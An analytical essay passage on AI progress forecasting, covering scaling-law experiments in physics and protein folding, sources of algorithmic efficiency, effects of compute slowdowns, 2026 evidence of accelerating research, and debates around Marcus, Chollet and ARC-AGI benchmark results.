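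Even committed believers in scaling have found that architecture still matters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen suggested that developers might drop self-attention and use simpler networks, because the choice "all washes out at scale". Branwen later added that these networks were surprisingly competitive in research but had "remained distinctly inferior", and that nobody used them in practice.

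### Symmetry in physics

Physics allows cleaner tests, because physicists know some symmetries exactly. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. An equivariant network f has this rule built in, so rotating its input x always rotates its output to match: f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. An ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples, and its designers can help by training it on rotated copies of the data, a technique called data augmentation.

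In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer that was as similar in structure as possible. The task involved simulated objects that fall and collide. Each model received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. The researchers trained both models at compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

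The fitted exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, largely overlap, so the experiment found no clear difference in how fast the models improved with compute. But the equivariant model's loss was about half as large throughout the range, which is a change in the scaling law's offset. By its fitted scaling law, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

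That saving may be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted the arithmetic that each model should need in theory, but models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their equivariant model used the chips especially inefficiently. Better software might fix this, though the standard transformer has benefited from years of software optimization because so many people use it.

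Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, did find that the exponent changes. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, which chemists would otherwise have to calculate with slow quantum-mechanical methods. All four were message-passing networks, in which each atom repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours, but they differed in how much geometry the designers had built in.

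| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent b | Fall in error with 10 times the compute | Extra compute for a tenfold lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% | 11 million times |
| EGNN | Symmetry, using simple direction vectors | 0.173 | 33% | 600,000 times |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetry, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% | 8,300 times |
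| eSEN | Symmetry, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 60% | 300 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents and assume that the scaling laws continue to hold. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's confidence intervals for the exponents are narrow, at 0.141 to 0.143 for the unconstrained network and 0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN, so chance in the fit cannot explain the difference. Inefficient use of chips cannot explain it either, because the networks with more built-in geometry also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of training time.

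They also tried to give the unconstrained network the benefit of symmetry without changing its architecture. In one experiment, they penalised it for predictions that broke the symmetry, using five rotated copies of each example. This took about six times as much compute per example and left the exponent unchanged. In another, they trained it on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network eventually began to memorise its examples and stopped following the scaling law. Random rotations fixed this but only restored the old exponent of about 0.14. eSEN kept its higher exponent, so its advantage continued to grow.

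Ngo and Ravanbakhsh concluded that designers should not leave a model to discover basic symmetries, especially at large scale. This contradicts the bitter lesson and is the strongest evidence against Sutton among these experiments. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers groups of four atoms at once. Symmetry alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three degrees of freedom, so removing them should make a large molecule only slightly simpler. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used more detailed geometric quantities within eSEN, its exponent improved again, even though the network already had rotational symmetry. Much of the advantage may therefore come from describing geometry well.

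Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out plain transformers, the competitor Sutton's supporters would most want to see, because training became unstable at larger sizes. Other teams might have found a way to stabilise it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post based on experience of training models, also warns that scaling is less straightforward than people assume. Every network in the experiment had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the scaling laws may not hold at industrial scale.

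The two studies are compatible. Brehmer and colleagues' intervals are wide enough to allow a modest difference in exponents, but not the near-tripling that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. The studies used different tasks and architectures, and collisions are hard to predict because the forces change almost instantly, a difficulty unrelated to rotation. Building in an exact symmetry can therefore give an advantage that grows with compute on some problems and stays constant on others. The unconstrained model did not catch up in either study.

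### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and as with any other molecule, rotating it does not change that shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which made a breakthrough in predicting these shapes in 2020, had a specialised design. It kept a record for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly revised each record using those that linked the pair to a third amino acid, because the three distances between three points constrain one another.

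Developers have since removed much of this machinery. Brehmer and colleagues report that the team behind AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and used data augmentation instead. AlphaFold 3 still has a version of the triangular updates, but Apple's SimpleFold (2025) replaces both these and the pair records with standard transformer blocks, and learns the symmetries from its training data. Its largest version, with three billion parameters, performed competitively on standard folding tests.

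Protein folding therefore supports Sutton's view more than the force-field experiment does, even though both concern molecules and the same exact symmetry. But "competitively" means only that the general design roughly caught up. SimpleFold also retains some specialised knowledge, including a training objective that measures whether the distances between nearby atoms are right. Apple trained it partly on structures predicted by earlier folding programs, so the specialised designs supplied some of its data. Without a comparison of both designs at several equal budgets, nobody can tell from this history whether they differ in their exponents or only in their offsets.

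### Scarce data or scarce compute

Built-in assumptions are most useful when data is scarce, and more compute is then a poor substitute for them. If a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and uses each of them once, the data term in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula stays fixed, so the loss cannot fall below 1.89 however large the model is. Even unlimited compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.08. The shortage of data sets a minimum loss above the limit E, and a design that learns more from each example lowers that minimum.

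Developers can get more out of a fixed dataset by training on it several times. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that a few passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text for the same total compute. Brehmer and colleagues found that data augmentation, which transforms the examples differently on each pass, can make many more passes useful. With few training examples, their equivariant transformer had a large advantage over a standard one. But the standard one learned just as much from the data when they trained it with augmentation for thousands of passes.

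Augmentation lets a developer use compute to make up for missing data, but only if someone already knows which changes to the data are harmless. People still supply the knowledge that physics works the same way in every direction, whether an engineer puts it into the network or into the training examples. Brooks made a similar point when he complained that engineers had moved human knowledge instead of removing it. Nobody knows an equally exact and powerful rule for language or scientific research.

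When data is plentiful and compute is scarce, the results depend more on the field. Convolution saved little or no compute in the largest image-recognition experiments. But built-in symmetry still halved the loss in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment when the models saw every example only once, and its advantage grew with compute in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment. Augmentation doesn't help here, because a model with an endless supply of fresh examples gains nothing from altered copies.

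Among the forecasting models, data is scarcest in Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis, where a single piece of experience can take months or years. Her formula makes the amount of experience proportional to K·P^α, where P is the number of parameters. A design that halved K would halve the training compute for a model of any size, while one that lowered α from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce compute by a larger factor for larger models. The reduction would be about ninefold for the three-billion-parameter model that learns video games like a person, and about 28-fold for a transformative model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At the growth rates in the earlier illustration, even the 28-fold reduction would bring the date forward by only one to three years. A new design would have to cut compute by more than five orders of magnitude to bring the date forward by a decade at the slower of those rates.

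## Can new ideas be counted as extra compute?

Cotra and Davidson start with a fixed compute requirement and treat a better algorithm as lowering it by some factor. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new approach to AI could make the requirement meaningless. Later experiments suggest that the most valuable ideas save more compute at larger scales, so a single factor cannot describe their effect.

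### Yudkowsky's objection

In an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected Cotra's figures for computation, parameters and experience to be wildly wrong for whatever method first produced AGI. He thought the first successful design might contain a large component that was not a neural network, and that some of the quantities might not apply to it.

Yudkowsky compared the brain's computation to its power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine would use power differently from a brain, and he thought the same was true of computation.

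Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if, for example, AI performance had improved steadily as machines used more power, and machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. Compute came much closer to meeting such conditions. This is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but the evidence comes from methods people have used so far, and Yudkowsky was writing about methods that nobody had found yet.

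Karnofsky's main defence was that Cotra's calculation gave a rough latest date, which a new paradigm could only bring forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this. The calculation gave a latest date only if the brute-force route worked, and he thought it probably would not. He suspected that a GPT-style network the size of a brain, trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

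Language models kept improving long after that, so this suspicion now looks wrong. Their improvement is not a clean test of it, though, because developers also changed the training data and the architecture, and added much more reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's model would be wrong whenever AGI arrived. AGI in 2040 would come by a route that nobody knew in 2021, so her parameters would describe the wrong system. If AGI came in 2025, some researchers might already know the route, but her estimate of the compute would be far too high. The argument favours earlier dates, because AGI might be reached in many ways and only one of them has to need less compute than brute force. Karnofsky inferred from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040.

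Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky had given no reason to expect a different route so soon. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the field's history. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because none worked very well. He still thought a dramatically new approach was a real possibility.

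Yudkowsky's objection is sound for one kind of invention. Suppose an old method levels off at 90% accuracy however much compute it gets, and a job requires 95%. If a new method reaches 95%, "compute needed with 2020 methods" is undefined, because no amount of compute would have gotten the old method there. In the formula from the previous section, the new method has lowered the limit E. But the objection doesn't imply a date for AGI, since even if there are many possible routes to it, they might all take a long time to find.

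### Where better algorithms come from

How soon a new approach might appear depends partly on whether researchers need compute to find it. Barnett's 2023 framework lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight, ideas that help only at scale, and experiments that use compute. Their consequences differ most clearly if the world's stock of AI compute stops growing.

If progress came from insight alone, researchers would carry on as before, since they would need only time to think. If the best ideas were useful only at scale, researchers could still come up with them but would gain little from using them. If progress came from experiments, progress would slow, because each generation of ideas tends to need larger tests than the last.

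If good ideas need scale or experiments, compute is the underlying cause of progress, which supports forecasters who focus on it. But this also undermines their models' assumption that algorithms improve with time, regardless of compute. In Cotra's model, for example, the compute needed to train transformative AI keeps falling even if spending has stopped growing.

Epoch AI gives examples of innovations that become more useful with scale and of others that become less useful. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason would plausibly have done little for GPT-2, but became very important for models as large as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Finding out which ones fail requires paying for larger tests.

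*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to sort known algorithms by whether their benefits depend on scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago surveyed several families of language models and tested some of the improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, while the transformer itself reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. The team based its classification partly on which algorithms appear only in large models. This is weak evidence, because developers of small models may have had other reasons for leaving those algorithms out.

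Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of advanced chips at a leading company, which is enough to show many effects of scale. Both points seem right. Researchers may not need a full-sized run to find a good algorithm, but the size of an adequate experiment has grown.

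### Gains that grow with scale

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier analysis had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find inventions that would account for the whole gain.

Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold when the changes were combined in one model. Even gains that do not depend on scale can therefore overlap, and a forecaster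 who multiplies overlapping gains will count some of the benefit twice.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they removed four post-2017 improvements from a transformer, its loss still fell with compute at almost the same rate as a modern transformer's. In the previous section's terms, the transformer raised the exponent b, and the later improvements lowered the offset A.

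Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute they use for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Changes that do not depend on scale contribute only a factor of 2.6, for a combined reduction of about 3,360 times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined factor might be as low as 20. They estimate that Moore's law would make hardware 32 times more efficient in ten years, so a developer who stayed at the smaller scale may have gained less from algorithms than from chips.

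The large figures depend on an extrapolation across more than five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents would change them greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the gap widens within the tested range is better supported than the factor of 352.

If a new method halves the compute needed for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale, no single multiplier can describe its gain at every scale.

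| Run with the new method | Advantage | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 times | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 times | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A forecaster who tests the method at 10²⁰ FLOP will measure a multiplier of two. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP with the old method, that multiplier implies the new method needs 5 × 10³⁵. But if the advantage keeps growing with scale, the new method needs only about 4 × 10³³, roughly a hundred times less. At the growth rates in the earlier illustration, assuming a constant multiplier would then make the forecast two to four years too late.

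The example also shows how growth in compute can be mistaken for new ideas. Between the second run and the third, the advantage over the old method doubles although nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case, the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. They estimate that it saves a constant factor of two over an ordinary transformer, so its progress relative to that baseline is zero. But relative to an LSTM, the same series of models becomes 63% more efficient every year because developers keep training larger ones.

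Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this bias is probably small in practice. Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with its recent predecessor, not with something as old as an LSTM. A software intelligence explosion would happen if AI systems improved AI algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stayed about the same, so it matters how much past progress depended on growing compute.

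In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company had instead tested the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it might have measured a factor of 2.5. The difference is modest for a single year, but such differences compound over the decades and dozen orders of magnitude that a forecast such as Cotra's covers.

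Some of the compute savings may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired publicly available training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small, and the ten tests used to compare the models were fairly easy. Still, the result fits Brooks's argument, because people put a great deal of work into collecting and filtering those texts.

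Part of the gain from data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That saving of more than thirtyfold excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation lets other developers catch up with less compute but doesn't give the leader a more capable model, so a forecast of the first transformative AI should leave out most of this gain. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains do not separate these sources well, and Epoch AI found that their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

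### The hardware lottery

If compute influences which ideas succeed, the kind of hardware matters as well as the amount of compute. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics processors, for example, were designed for video games but happen to be good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

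Hooker cites the capsule network as an idea that may have been held back by the available hardware. It was designed to help image-recognition systems better represent how the parts of an object fit together. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on the chips most AI researchers use. Nobody knows how well it would have done on hardware designed for it.

Hooker's argument weakens the historical case for the bitter lesson. She would agree with Sutton that methods which exploit available computation win, but she gives a reason to doubt that the winners were the best methods available. Each success also leads companies to build chips that suit the winning method even better, which makes rival methods more expensive to try.

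Forecasters can't easily count new ideas as extra compute because a FLOP is more useful to some methods than to others. Brehmer and colleagues' networks are a mild example, since their training times could differ tenfold for the same amount of arithmetic. A new paradigm might need far fewer operations than a transformer but still have to wait for chips that can perform them quickly. This version of Yudkowsky's objection could therefore support later dates, whereas the original supports earlier ones.

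### What follows if compute slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would follow if progress came only from experiments, Barnett's third source. They measured ability by time horizon, a statistic from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

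Their model starts from two assumptions. A system's time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E, but ideas may become harder to find as algorithms get better. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency also settles into steady growth:

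growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate. This gives:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The remaining term, γ, is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

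Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes built with much the same algorithms. On a log-log plot, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with similar slopes in both families, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

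They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability seven years later than they otherwise would.

The result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has, and AI systems that do research could make the effective workforce grow much faster.

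Under the formula in the appendix, if research compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling while staff grows 1.6-fold a year, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 43%. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year instead, the horizon would grow about 12% faster than before compute growth slowed. The tenfold figure is invented, and experiments might become a tighter bottleneck than the formula allows. But the forecast of a long delay still depends on the assumption that AI adds little to research.

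Gundlach and colleagues' results raise a similar concern about slowdowns, but for a different reason. If the largest efficiency gains grow with scale, a developer whose compute stops growing also stops getting larger gains from ideas it already has.

### Evidence from 2026

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI can improve faster only if compute grows faster. Several records from 2026 show faster improvement, and people disagree about how much of it came from compute.

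*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen data before any later training. The measurements cover 13 models and use a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a view close to Sutton's, that most of the varied techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from the one simple process of pretraining.

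If compute grows at a steady rate, ordinary scaling predicts that the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the loss should fall by a smaller amount each year. If the yearly fall does not get smaller, then the growth rate of compute, the algorithms or the data must have changed.

The comparison looks less dramatic once we examine the slow period. At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) to GPT-4 (about 0.91) was complete by early 2023 and accounts for about as much as the whole trend. OpenAI's base models seem to have improved very little over the next three years.

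This fits an explanation by the pseudonymous gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used compute that was already available. If so, the acceleration would be mostly a delayed return on ordinary inputs. The premise can accommodate that, but a model that predicts smooth progress would have missed both the pause and the jump.

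AI systems may also have helped. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI credits Codex, its coding agent, with contributing to insights about pretraining. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. A plot of loss against date cannot show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that would require knowing how much compute each model used and testing old and new methods at the same scale.

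Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this second stage of training.

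Reinforcement learning consumes compute and is one of the general methods Sutton favours, so its success supports the lesson. But it also makes it harder to count new ideas as extra compute, because a forecaster who judged o3 by its pretraining loss would have concluded that its effective compute had hardly grown since GPT-4o.

In Anthropic's case, the dispute is over whether AI has begun to replace compute as the main source of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate achieved before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI's work rather than extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts a roughly twofold speed-up from added research labour.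 He thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of compute would immediately cancel the benefit of more labour, though he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than because of AI assistance. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but if AI assistance had caused the second speed-up, the industry might have been expected to accelerate twice.

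Neither explanation fits a model in which algorithms improve smoothly with compute. Cotra's is that progress doubled because of labour that Whitfill and colleagues left out, while nostalgebraist's is that one new training method doubled the pace at each company that adopted it. Nostalgebraist's explanation is easier to reconcile with Barnett's argument, because the new method, a kind of reinforcement learning, probably needed strong base models, which took a great deal of compute to train.

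AI labour could improve judgement about which experiments to run, and that improvement is easy to count as extra compute. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to get a result can do as much with the same chips as a less skilled researcher could with twice the chips. But the gain belongs to research compute, E in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and it can grow without new chips. If AI systems halved the number of experiments needed for a given result each year, algorithms would improve as if the chips used for experiments had doubled each year, and a slowdown in chips would delay AI by less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Skill at choosing experiments may not, however, extend to inventing the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky had in mind.

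## Does scaling still need symbolic structure?

Yudkowsky thought the first AGI might contain a large component that was not a neural network. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that reliable AI needs such a component. He thinks it should handle explicit symbols, such as variables, rules and operations on them, as logic and program code do. If he is right, a compute-based forecast leaves out an invention that more compute may not produce. François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, doubts scaling for a different reason and designed a series of tests around that objection. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions of the tests, and the debate has shifted to what they needed to reach those scores.

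### Marcus on rules and variables

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, argued that networks which learn only statistical patterns do well on inputs close to their training examples and poorly on those further away. One of his oldest demonstrations uses a small network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1011, a person copies it correctly, but the network tends to output 1010 because training has only ever pushed its last digit towards 0. The one-line program f(x) = x copies 1011 correctly because x is a variable that can stand for any number, including those nobody has tried.

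Marcus also cites an experiment with infants that he and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard sentences made of new syllables, and paid more attention to the ones that broke the pattern. Because the syllables were new, the babies could not have relied on which sounds usually follow which. Marcus took this to mean that people can handle abstract rules very early in life.

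He wanted hybrid systems that kept neural networks for learning from data and added a symbolic part to store knowledge, reason with it and maintain an explicit model of the situation.

The copying example is weaker than the general argument. A designer can fix that network by making it use the same weights for every digit, which is the assumption behind convolution, and a large model with varied training may learn to copy without a designer's help. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) makes a more general case that resembles Marcus's. It argues that neural networks need added techniques to apply rules consistently, because nothing in their architecture requires them to. The paper presents large networks' persistent trouble with Chollet's puzzles as exactly what this theory predicts, but that trouble ended soon after the paper appeared.

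### Chollet on skill and learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging a system's intelligence by its skill at a task, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without most of its notation, his measure is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

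Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalising is harder when the task differs more from what the system has already seen. If one program reaches a given standard at a new game after ten games and another takes ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's formula for intelligence puts priors in the denominator, so a program full of hand-written chess knowledge gets little credit. Chollet therefore shares some of Sutton's distrust of built-in knowledge. But he leaves compute out of the formula and treats computational efficiency as a separate matter. A machine that used a vast amount of electricity to learn from three examples could still score well, so his definition does not by itself rule out progress through scale.

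*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That is enough to make a measure of learning efficiency useful to a forecaster, because a system that needs millions of examples of every job will automate the economy much more slowly than one that needs three.

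### How the puzzles work

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with his paper. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 by 30 cells, and an extra grid whose partner is missing. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the extra grid.

A task might show three pairs of grids, with several green outlines in the first grid of each pair. In the second grid, every closed outline has a yellow interior, while outlines with a gap remain empty. The extra grid has larger, oddly shaped outlines, one with a one-cell gap. Most people would see the rule after a pair or two. Finding it takes a sense of objects and of inside and outside, but no book knowledge. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help.

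For several years, hand-built symbolic programs led the field. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started, reports that 913 teams entered the first public contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of grid operations that people had written. Larger language models did little better than smaller ones, and GPT-4.5 reached about 10%, according to The Decoder.

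Scores rose once systems did more computation on each task when answering it. In 2024, networks that trained briefly on a task's own examples reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made further progress by reasoning at length before answering.

This history counts against the scaling hypothesis but fits the bitter lesson fairly well. Making the existing kind of model larger was not enough, but the methods that worked were learning and something close to search. A forecaster extrapolating from ARC scores and pretraining compute up to GPT-4.5 would have predicted almost no progress.

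### The record to November 2026

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its tasks take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the original. The organisers told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66% in their test of 400 people, but that the combined answers of any five to ten of them usually included all the correct ones. ARC Prize calls its puzzles 100% solvable by humans in the sense that some people solve each one.

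ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the still grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a program that wins by blindly trying everything still scores badly.

The table shows some leading models' scores, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-setup score for GPT-6.2 comes from an ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the last two rows are for the version called Astra.

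| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best models at the time | – | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

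The foundation doubts that the gains on ARC-AGI-2 came entirely from better reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. The hidden puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already practised. During the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers ARC files use for them, although nobody had given it the numbering, so its training data evidently included ARC data.

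A press article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* reports that Chollet thinks OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on such training in 2025. He calls it "preemptive brute forcing". GPT-5.6's scores fit his suspicion, since it had almost mastered ARC-AGI-2 but could barely play the games. However, the way ARC Prize ran the games turned out to explain part of its poor performance on them.

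The ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to explain away. In the adapted setup, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than machines, but it now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure. Heavy training on similar games might still have helped Astra, but the designers checked each new game against existing video games and the rest of their collection to keep it distinct.

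Chollet acknowledged that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It had said the same before any model did well on them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that ARC as a whole may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

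### The software around the model

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% results came from the same trained network. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

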